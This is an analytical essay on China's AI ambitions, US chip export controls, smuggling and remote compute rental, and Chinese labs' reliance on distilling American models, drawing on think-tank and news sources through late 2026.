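Many China specialists think that Beijing sees AI mainly as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, valuable for its use in many industries. Transformer quotes four people with versions of this view. Sheehan says the Party has long judged AI by what it can do for the Party's economic, political and social goals over the next five years, and the AI+ initiative fits that approach. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration, partly because of Beijing's policies and partly because they have fewer chips. Graham Webster, of Stanford, hears little in China of the "epic, messianic narrative" that Americans attach to AGI. Kwan Yee Ng, of the consultancy Concordia AI in Beijing, argues that spreading AI suits a country with a strong industrial base and plenty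 of data from particular industries.

Even so, Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that AI is "far and away" the technology that China cares most about. In his account, Americans treat each safety incident or mathematical breakthrough as a clue to whether AGI is close, while China's political leaders have not assumed in advance that it is, so they see the same events as news about a useful technology.

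The documents fit this view well, but they are limited evidence, because a government that wanted to surprise its rivals would be unlikely to announce an AGI project in a five-year plan. The government's actions are better evidence. According to Transformer, it has made no concerted move to gather computing power in one place, which a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

### The case that Beijing wants AGI

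The most detailed case on the other side came from William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), they described how the city was introducing AI into its industry, commerce and social supervision. This AI becomes more capable as it learns from real-world data. They argued that China saw this as a path to AGI that would also reinforce the state's ideology.

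If they are right, spreading AI and pursuing AGI can be the same activity. Americans looking for a Chinese AGI project will look for an enormous data centre, because that is how American labs work. Chinese scientists more often expect human-level AI to require interaction with the physical world, as the Oxford researcher Zilan Qian explains in an essay that Thompson quotes. Qian thinks each country's picture of AGI depends on what it already has, abundant chips in America and factories in China, so neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building. This argument is hard to test, because if every robot in a Wuhan warehouse counts as part of an AGI programme, no Chinese policy on AI could be evidence that China doesn't have one.

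Another version of the case is that Beijing has not yet decided to pursue AGI but would quickly do so if it came to believe in it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay helped to popularise the idea of a race, expected the Party to "wake up" to AGI. China's leaders certainly care about technological competition. According to CCTV's (央视网) *人工智能蓬勃兴起 锻造高质量发展新引擎* (2026), Xi regards faster AI development as an important way to win the initiative in that competition. The Party can also change course abruptly, as when it dropped its zero-Covid policy within weeks at the end of 2022.

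The Chinese state can also redirect companies. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes Chinese labs as fierce commercial competitors that put far more effort into fighting one another than into any common plan. But he accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. The state has recently pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

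China's industry ministry puts the country's total computing power for AI at 2,185 exaflops, according to Zhao and Zhou. If that figure uses the common 16-bit measure, it equals roughly 2.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which each manage about one thousandth of an exaflop. If the state called on a tenth of the total, it would have the equivalent of some 220,000 H100s, a cluster that would have been among the largest in the world in 2025. But the total is spread across many kinds of chip in many cities, and those chips are already serving customers. Training one model on such a collection is much harder than training it on the same number of identical chips in one building.

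Fear of American AI might be Beijing's main reason to change its mind. In September Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. He called for stronger security, a defensive response. But a few successful attacks could persuade him and his colleagues that China needs equally powerful models of its own.

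### Signs that would separate the two views

Since official texts can't settle the question, it helps to ask what an outsider would see in each case.

| Sign | If Beijing mainly wants to spread AI | If Beijing is running an AGI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Many data centres serve many customers | One or two labs get a large share |
| State money | Most goes to chips, robots and industrial uses | Frontier labs get large, sustained funding |
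| Secrecy | Companies decide what to publish | The state orders labs to withhold their best work |
| Travel | Researchers travel much as other professionals do | Researchers at frontier labs need permission to leave |
| Military projects | The armed forces buy drones and planning software | The armed forces help to set the labs' research goals |
| Local AGI programmes | Cities compete to attract companies | The central government gives each city a part of one project |

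China's restriction on buying American chips is the best evidence against a crash programme. In 2026, after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required companies to get its approval before buying any. According to Graylin, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggested that none had been sold. Graylin concludes that China is slowing down its own labs. A government that believed AGI was two years away, and that the winner would dominate the world, would probably have taken every chip it could get. The restriction fits better with a patient plan, in which China accepts slower progress now to avoid depending on American suppliers later.

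The state puts money into frontier companies, though not on an American scale. A national AI investment fund began in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, and the governments of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu that year. By Transformer's count, Zhipu raised about $2 billion, including its share offering. Even if all of that had come from the state, it would be less than a sixth of the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the government would give him nothing.

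According to Graylin, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before it became famous in January 2025. That would be very odd if DeepSeek had belonged to a secret state project. Chinese labs have since begun to keep more of their best models to themselves, which could fit such a project but also fits companies that need revenue. Alibaba's managers, for example, have argued about whether free models lose them too many sales.

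Travel restrictions fit the AGI view somewhat better. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The state evidently regards these people as valuable and fears losing them or their secrets. It might feel the same about experts on batteries or chipmaking, so the restrictions show that AI matters to Beijing, but not which kind of AI it wants.

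The armed forces are a poor guide for a similar reason. Janes, a defence publisher, notes that the five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI, autonomous systems and networked information. Drone swarms don't require AGI. It would be more telling if officers were directing research at a frontier lab, but there is no public evidence that they are.

The clearest official support for AGI by name comes from local governments. Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it in 2023 and backs Zhu Songchun's institute. Wuhan has the programme that Hannas and Chang described. These efforts are real, but Chinese cities routinely compete to host whatever industry the central government favours, and a city that uses the broad Chinese term for AGI can count almost any software company as progress towards it.

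Together, these signs make a crash programme unlikely as of late 2026. They are weaker evidence about a smaller or slower effort, especially one that relied on robots and new kinds of model instead of a huge data centre. Chips are probably the first thing to watch for early warning of a change, because the state would struggle to redirect hundreds of thousands of them without its cloud companies and their customers noticing.

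### What the state's aim changes

Chinese companies could still pursue AGI even if their government doesn't, because the state can let DeepSeek and Zhipu carry on, as it has so far. The American companies' rivals would then be other companies, limited to the money and chips that companies can get. They might still succeed, but probably later than a state that was willing to neglect its other industries, so a restriction in the United States would have more time to work.

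China's aim also affects which American restrictions would hurt the United States in the competition. If Beijing is mostly competing to put AI into factories and hospitals, American companies could still compete with their existing models under a limit on training more powerful ones. A rule that made it hard for American hospitals to use AI would set the United States back more, even though it would not slow the development of more powerful models.

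A state that feared losing control of AI could stop its labs, and the Party has an extra motive to, because it does not tolerate rival centres of power. So far this fear has led the Party to demand control over AI, but it has not been willing to slow down. Rapley (2026) writes in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Chinese officials say the United States is welcome to slow its own models if it is worried about them, but they don't intend to slow China's progress.

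Part of the explanation may be that Chinese labs are behind. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that worried American companies, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. If officials think the same way, their fear of losing control will grow as Chinese models improve. Beijing would then be most willing to restrain its labs when they had nearly caught up, just when it had the most reason to believe China could win.

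## How export controls change what rivals can build

How soon Chinese labs catch up depends partly on how many advanced chips they can use. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to limit that number through export controls, so that a rival that wants powerful AI can't build it soon.

*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) calls access to chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which has an interest in strict controls, but Chinese companies describe the problem similarly. Feith, a former American security official, testified in 2026 that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had all publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint.

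### From chips to finished models

Labs use compute at every stage of their work. They run many small experiments to find which designs and training methods are worth pursuing, then combine the best of them in a large training run that produces the model. Every answer the model then gives to a customer also uses compute. An agent that works on a task for hours uses far more than a chatbot that answers one question.

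A chip shortage hurts training, research and serving customers in different ways. If a training run takes three months on 100,000 chips, it would take two and a half years on 10,000 of the same chips, so a lab with 10,000 would train a smaller model instead. With fewer chips, a lab also runs fewer experiments and takes longer to find better methods. These delays add up because each generation of models builds on the last. If the lab doesn't have enough chips to serve all its customers, it loses revenue it could have spent on research.

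Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, ran into the last of these problems in 2026. It released its K3 model in July and soon had to stop accepting new subscribers because it was short of compute (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). In October it released a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, and some customers who paid 199 yuan a month complained that a few complex tasks nearly used up their allowance (01Founder, 2026, *KIMI之殇*). Moonshot had to divide its chips between research and serving customers. Demand was also growing quickly across China, where users and companies processed about 500 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) each day in June, nearly four times as many as in December 2025.

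The United States can limit a lab's compute by restricting the machines that make chips, the chips, the memory that goes with them, or the right to rent chips in another country. The hardest machines to replace are those for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot legally buy them. Without them, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has been stuck at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, several years behind the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

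Export controls do little to limit China's other resources. China has plenty of trained researchers, and Chhabra said the country added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. With so much electricity, a Chinese lab can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, if it can get them.

### What Washington has controlled since 2022

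The controls have become stricter overall, but the last two presidents have both had to revise them, and President Trump has also loosened them.

| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the first rules |
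| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and blacklists 140 more companies |
| January 2025 | Creates a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration abandons in May |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rules, which in effect bans it |
| July 2025 | Reverses the decision on the H20 |
| December 2025 | Announces that Nvidia may sell China the H200, a much stronger chip |
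| January 2026 | Formally begins to consider H200 licences case by case |
| November 2026 | Requires licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

Before January 2026, American officials' default was to refuse applications to sell H200 chips to China. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the change a notable loosening, since the H200 is only slightly less advanced than the best American chips. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the American think tank IAPS, estimated that sales up to the permitted limit would raise China's total processing power in 2026 by more than 250% over what it would otherwise have. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek alone could match Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centres, as it stood in March 2026. IAPS also thought that nobody could reliably keep the chips from the Chinese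 armed forces once they were in the country.

In practice, Beijing's own restrictions on buying H200s kept sales close to zero, so China got little of this compute. Chinese labs could still legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. The rule of November 2026 is meant to end this. According to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026), its purpose is to stop anyone from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

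Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre reaches the threshold with around 760 of them, while frontier labs now train models on hundreds of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster between buildings.

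Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. Buyers with an American headquarters are exempt.

Congress may go further. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H200's. When lawmakers first moved to add such measures in July, they also chose the Chip Security Act, which would let officials check where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act,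 which would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking tools. Beijing called the plans a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Stockpiles and smuggling

Export controls stop future purchases, but a lab keeps the chips it already owns. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the controls began in October 2022. The first version of the controls also let Nvidia sell the H800 to China for another year. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the basis of the R1 model that made it famous in January 2025.

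A stockpile of chips matters less as time passes. Suppose a Chinese lab owns a tenth as much compute as an American competitor whose compute doubles every year. If the Chinese lab can't buy any more, it will have one eightieth as much after three years, and some of its chips will have failed.

Smuggling adds to China's supply of restricted chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. That would be about 750,000 to 1 million chips if each chip and its supporting equipment use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts.

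Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan says it sends to China. Some of this difference is innocent. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it, so a server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which companies may freely sell to China. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers are that expensive.

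Nanos and his co-authors estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it had been AI servers at $400,000 each, with the usual eight chips per server, that would have been about 220,000 chips. They think even more chips reach China from the United States itself. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry. Much of that data is private, so outsiders can check the trade figures more easily than the total of 1.5 gigawatts.

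Individual cases are much smaller. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Thirty-two servers would normally hold 256 chips, which is enough for useful experiments but far too few to train a frontier model.

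American enforcement has been weak at times. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused this investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. Commerce also delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months, although Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted it to act. It blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, after the affair had become a public scandal.

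### Rented data centres

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and, until November 2026, mostly legal. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese companies used foreign cloud services to get around the limits on chips. Moonshot was looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe weeks before the rule changed, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026).

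The new rule had an effect almost immediately. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Data centre owners with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for such projects on hold. The hourly rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 within weeks. Rental prices fluctuate for other reasons too, but a drop is what one would expect if many customers had to leave the market.

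Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the company expected this to stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. This is a direct estimate of what the rule could do to a leading Chinese lab, though it is a forecast relayed by anonymous sources. The effect on Moonshot's progress would also depend on how much each release improved. If one yearly release made as much progress as two half-yearly ones had, the main difference would be that Moonshot's newest model was on average six months old instead of three. If each yearly release made only as much progress as a half-yearly one had, Moonshot would advance at half its former speed, and each year it would fall about six months further behind a leader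 that kept its pace.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. American safeguards against distillation had already helped delay it, and one person told reporters that the new rule could push it into 2027.

The rule still leaves gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Suppliers need a licence only if they know who the customers will be, which gives a Chinese lab a reason to hide behind a shell company. A lab could also rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centres. It could use them to run experiments or serve customers, but it would struggle to train one large model on them, because chips have to exchange data constantly during training.

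Officials can also grant the licences, so the rule lets the American government control how much compute Chinese companies rent, but doesn't set the amount.

### Chinese chips and the memory they need

If China could make enough good chips, the controls on buying and renting foreign ones would matter much less. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC manufactures most of them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. According to Huawei's published plans, its next chip, due in 2026, would be less powerful than the best one it already sold, possibly because its manufacturers could not make the better design in large numbers.

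China also makes far fewer chips. Feith compared estimates of production in 2026. Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, and the American side about 6.89 million, or 43 to 111 times as many. Huawei is by far the most important Chinese chip designer, though not the only one.

Memory is a large part of the problem. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Without enough HBM, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data, especially when running models for customers. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs eight stacks, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, so a million stacks are enough for only 125,000 chips. Huawei bought a great deal of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, but it can use each stack only once.

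Futurum is more optimistic about China than American supporters of the controls are. It reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT was shipping high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 comparable to what the Korean company SK Hynix had shipped in volume in 2024, and planned to produce the next generation in 2027. This would put China about one product generation behind. Making enough HBM is harder than making a comparable product, however, and in October 2026 01Founder still listed manufacturing, HBM and packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, as limits on the supply of Chinese chips.

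DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950-series chips. If five of them matched one top American chip, the full set would match about 32,000. That is a lot for a Chinese start-up, and it shows that labs can build large clusters without Nvidia. But it is far fewer than the 280,000 H200s that IAPS thought would let DeepSeek match a leading American data centre.

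### Doing more with fewer chips

A lab can also find methods that need less compute. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes K3's success to months of work on model design and training techniques, which Moonshot's chief executive described at an Nvidia conference in March. In November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model, and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

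The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concludes from progress like this that Chinese companies are separating AI progress from the amount of hardware they own. Liu (2026) reported in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that K3 revived investors' doubts in July about Silicon Valley's expensive approach, but the analysts Liu cited expected demand for compute to keep rising.

A method that halves the cost of training is worth more to a lab with a million chips than to one with 50,000, as long as both can use it. Chinese labs have published many of their methods, so American labs can usually copy them. To cancel out a tenfold disadvantage in compute, a Chinese lab would have to remain ten times as efficient as its American competitors, who are also looking for savings. Efficiency can also fail to relieve a shortage. Moonshot cut its price for a million input tokens from 20 yuan for K3 to 13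 yuan for K3.1 Pro, but agents on complex tasks can use millions of tokens, and subscribers still ran out of them.

Efficient methods help most when a lab wants to reach a level that others have already passed. The compute needed for a given level of ability falls every year, so controls that stop a rival from matching this year's best model now may not stop it from doing so two years later.

### How large the gap could become

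Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, estimated how the gap in compute would develop under two American policies. It compared all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

In the first scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach, and Chinese companies may rent American AI compute through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce strict controls on remote access and smuggling, and withdraw the licences for H200s. Rhodium considered a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production under each policy.

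| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes a large difference in 2027, when Chinese factories can't yet replace what the controls block. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how well those factories do. If they do badly, Chinese firms have a seventeenth as much compute as the United States under strict enforcement and a fifth as much under the transactional policy. If they do well, Chinese firms have a fifth as much under strict enforcement and a third as much under the transactional policy.

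Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between these two is more likely than either one. Fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House may keep the United States from committing to either. Rhodium also thinks that both policies require the government to stop smuggling and unregulated renting first. Otherwise Chinese companies would have little reason to use the American cloud services that the transactional approach offers them.

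The 12-fold gap in the scenarios is in compute, and does not mean that Chinese models are a twelfth as good or twelve years behind. Suppose that each side's compute doubles every year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. The follower's effective compute would then grow sixfold each year. With a seventh of the leader's compute, it would need about 13 months to match what the leader can train today, and with a twelfth, about 17 months. Strict enforcement would therefore add roughly four months to the delay in 2027. By 2030, it would add about eight months if Chinese chip production had done badly.

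These rates are invented, and slower progress in methods would make the delays longer. Chinese labs were closer behind than this in 2026, partly because they copied. But the calculation shows why a large difference in chips may delay a rival only modestly. If American labs stopped while Chinese labs kept improving at these rates, a lead based on 12 times as much compute would last less than a year and a half.

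The gap also depends on what the United States builds. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy whose other half is expanding compute in America and its partner countries. A limit on the size of American training runs would leave part of that advantage unused, though American companies could still use the extra compute for experiments, safety research and serving customers.

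### Whether controls push China to make its own chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, argue that strict controls are self-defeating. A Chinese lab that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to buy Huawei's, which are weaker and harder to program. Blocking Nvidia's sales would send those customers to Huawei, giving it the revenue and experience it needs to improve. Allowing the sales would keep China dependent on a supplier that Washington can influence. Nvidia would profit from looser controls, but the mechanism is plausible.

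China began trying to make its own chips well before the US export controls of October 2022. In 2014 its government published a national plan for the chip industry and set up a state investment fund of about 139 billion yuan. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019, and a third of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in May 2024. The biggest increase came after the controls, but the United States had already begun to restrict sales to Huawei by 2019, so only the first fund clearly came before American pressure. The controls may well have made Beijing willing to spend more on a goal it already had.

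China's response when the United States loosened its export rules suggests that access to American chips has not made it less interested in its own. After Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. After Washington allowed the H200, they made companies ask for permission to buy it. China had also committed the money for its third chip fund more than a year before the H200 concession, according to the newsletter AI Central.

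Alternatively, Beijing may once have been willing to depend on Nvidia, until the original controls in 2022 persuaded it never to do so again. AI Central suggests that each American reversal taught Chinese planners that they could lose access at any time. If so, Huang was right about the original controls, but his remedy would still be unlikely to work now, because planners who learned that lesson won't forget it when the next shipment is approved.

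Chinese companies and the Chinese government differ over buying American chips. The companies keep trying to buy, rent or smuggle Nvidia chips because they need to finish their next models. If the companies could choose, American sales would probably take customers from Huawei. But the government can prevent this, and it largely did with the H200.

The argument is also stronger against bans on chips than against bans on the tools for making them. A chip ban increases demand for Huawei's chips, while a tool ban limits how many Huawei can supply. Blocking chips but letting the tools through therefore gives China both a reason to build its own industry and the means to do it. Washington has been much less thorough about the tools. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was still the world's largest market for chipmaking equipment, and that gaps in the rules on servicing helped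 Chinese factories keep restricted machines running.

Rhodium's numbers allow a rough test of Huang's case. If he is completely right, Chinese chip production would grow quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under the transactional policy. The gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but the gap in 2027 would still be wider under strict enforcement. If Chinese production would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement would leave a larger gap in 2030 as well. For Huang's policy to be the better choice, the harm from strict controls would have to appear after 2030 or exceed the difference between Rhodium's weak and strong cases.

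The value of export controls therefore depends heavily on when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects AI to be building its own successors by 2028 has little reason to worry about the chips Huawei might make in 2033, while someone who expects decades of gradual progress should care more about who supplies the world's chips in the long run. Rhodium describes a similar divide in the American debate, in which Anthropic and others are convinced that the next few years are decisive, and Huang treats self-improving AI as another step in normal development.

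### Four years of delay

After four years of export controls, a lack of chips has not stopped Chinese companies from building models near the frontier. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters and scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar score.

Chhabra thinks this is the wrong standard and that we should ask where China would be without the controls. No one can know, but the evidence points to a substantial effect. Moonshot turned away subscribers, Chinese labs paid smugglers and foreign landlords for chips that Americans could simply order, and Moonshot expects to release models half as often if it loses its overseas compute. Companies would not go to such trouble for chips they could easily do without. The controls have probably had the greatest effect on how many experiments Chinese labs run and how many people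 they serve, since a lab short of chips can still concentrate them on one important training run.

Much of this delay depends on American choices. The controls before November 2026 left renting chips legal, and officials were slow to act against smuggling, so the results so far come from controls with gaps. Stricter controls might delay China more, particularly before its own factories can expand. They could also fail if the US government grants too many licences or reverses its policy again.

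Supporters of the controls often defend them on safety grounds. As Rhodium Group summarizes their case, the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows too. Export controls can slow China somewhat without its agreement. But a longer lead gives safety researchers more time only if American labs are willing to give up some of it by slowing down. If they keep building as fast as before, they will reach dangerous systems just as soon.

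## Whether rivals set their own pace or follow the leader

If American labs slowed down, how much of their lead they lost would depend on how much Chinese progress comes from copying them. A rival committed to racing would keep its pace and gain a month on the Americans for every month of progress they gave up, while a follower would soon have less to copy and would slow down too. Pass-through is the share of the leader's slowdown that also slows the follower, from 0 to 1. If pass-through is high, rivals may still build powerful AI, but they would build it later if the leader slowed down.

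tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people who favour pacing should ask how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. They divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones, such as Chinese researchers and data, and American ones, such as distillation, espionage and smuggled chips. The American share is not the same thing as pass-through, however. Smuggled chips would keep running in Chinese data centres however slowly American labs moved.

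### How a follower learns from a leader

Followers have long learned from published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. Leading American labs now publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size and how the company trained it.

Even a release without explanation shows competitors that something is possible. A lab that doesn't know which of ten research directions will work has to spread its chips among them, but once a competitor succeeds with one, the lab can concentrate its chips on that one. The American hydrogen bomb test of 1952 helped Soviet physicists in this way.

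Distillation has spread from academic experiments to industry in China, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Distillation appeals to labs with few chips because the expensive model has to answer each question only once. But the new model doesn't acquire all of the original's abilities, and training it still takes compute. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would depend on other people's breakthroughs.

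Chinese developers also got American ideas from open-weight models when they were building on Llama. Open-weight models are a less important source of American ideas now, because Chinese labs make most of the best ones. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8, while a Qwen model that Alibaba had released in July scored 145.8.

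People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, as Yao Shunyu presumably did when he left OpenAI for Tencent. Others steal it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while he was starting a business in China.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts models a year or two behind, keeps the gap that small by smuggling chips and taking American advances, and tries to win by putting AI to better use. A country that really chose this strategy would have a high pass-through.

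### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers, and that results kept improving with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the method and hid the models' raw reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from copying it.

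DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November, and released the finished R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 136.6 for o1-mini and 142.7 for the full o1, which OpenAI had released on 17 December. DeepSeek had therefore passed o1-mini about four months after o1-mini's release, but had not quite matched the full o1.

DeepSeek did not have to copy its main technique, because it had published its own form of reinforcement learning in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. Its paper on R1 describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which began as DeepSeek's general-purpose V3 model. Without showing it examples of good reasoning, the researchers gave it problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. Its first-attempt score on a hard American mathematics contest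 rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Researchers elsewhere soon saw similar effects when they used the method on much smaller models.

American officials think DeepSeek copied as well. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the lab of organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities from American models for R1 and V3. DeepSeek has said it did not deliberately train V3 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages it used contained some. Both accounts may be partly right. The final R1 learned from thousands of worked examples as well as from reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't check where all the examples came from.

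The least disputed thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI was the knowledge that large-scale reinforcement learning would work. DeepSeek was already using the technique for mathematics, so it would probably have found this out eventually. If OpenAI had released o1 six months later, R1 would probably have come later too, but perhaps by less than six months, which would mean a pass-through between 0 and 1.

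### The accusations of 2026

American companies and officials made much larger accusations in 2026. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of those exchanges. By September Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

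That month the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies estimate that these companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The companies allegedly reach American models through proxy services known as transfer stations, share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. In October, Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) relayed a report that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

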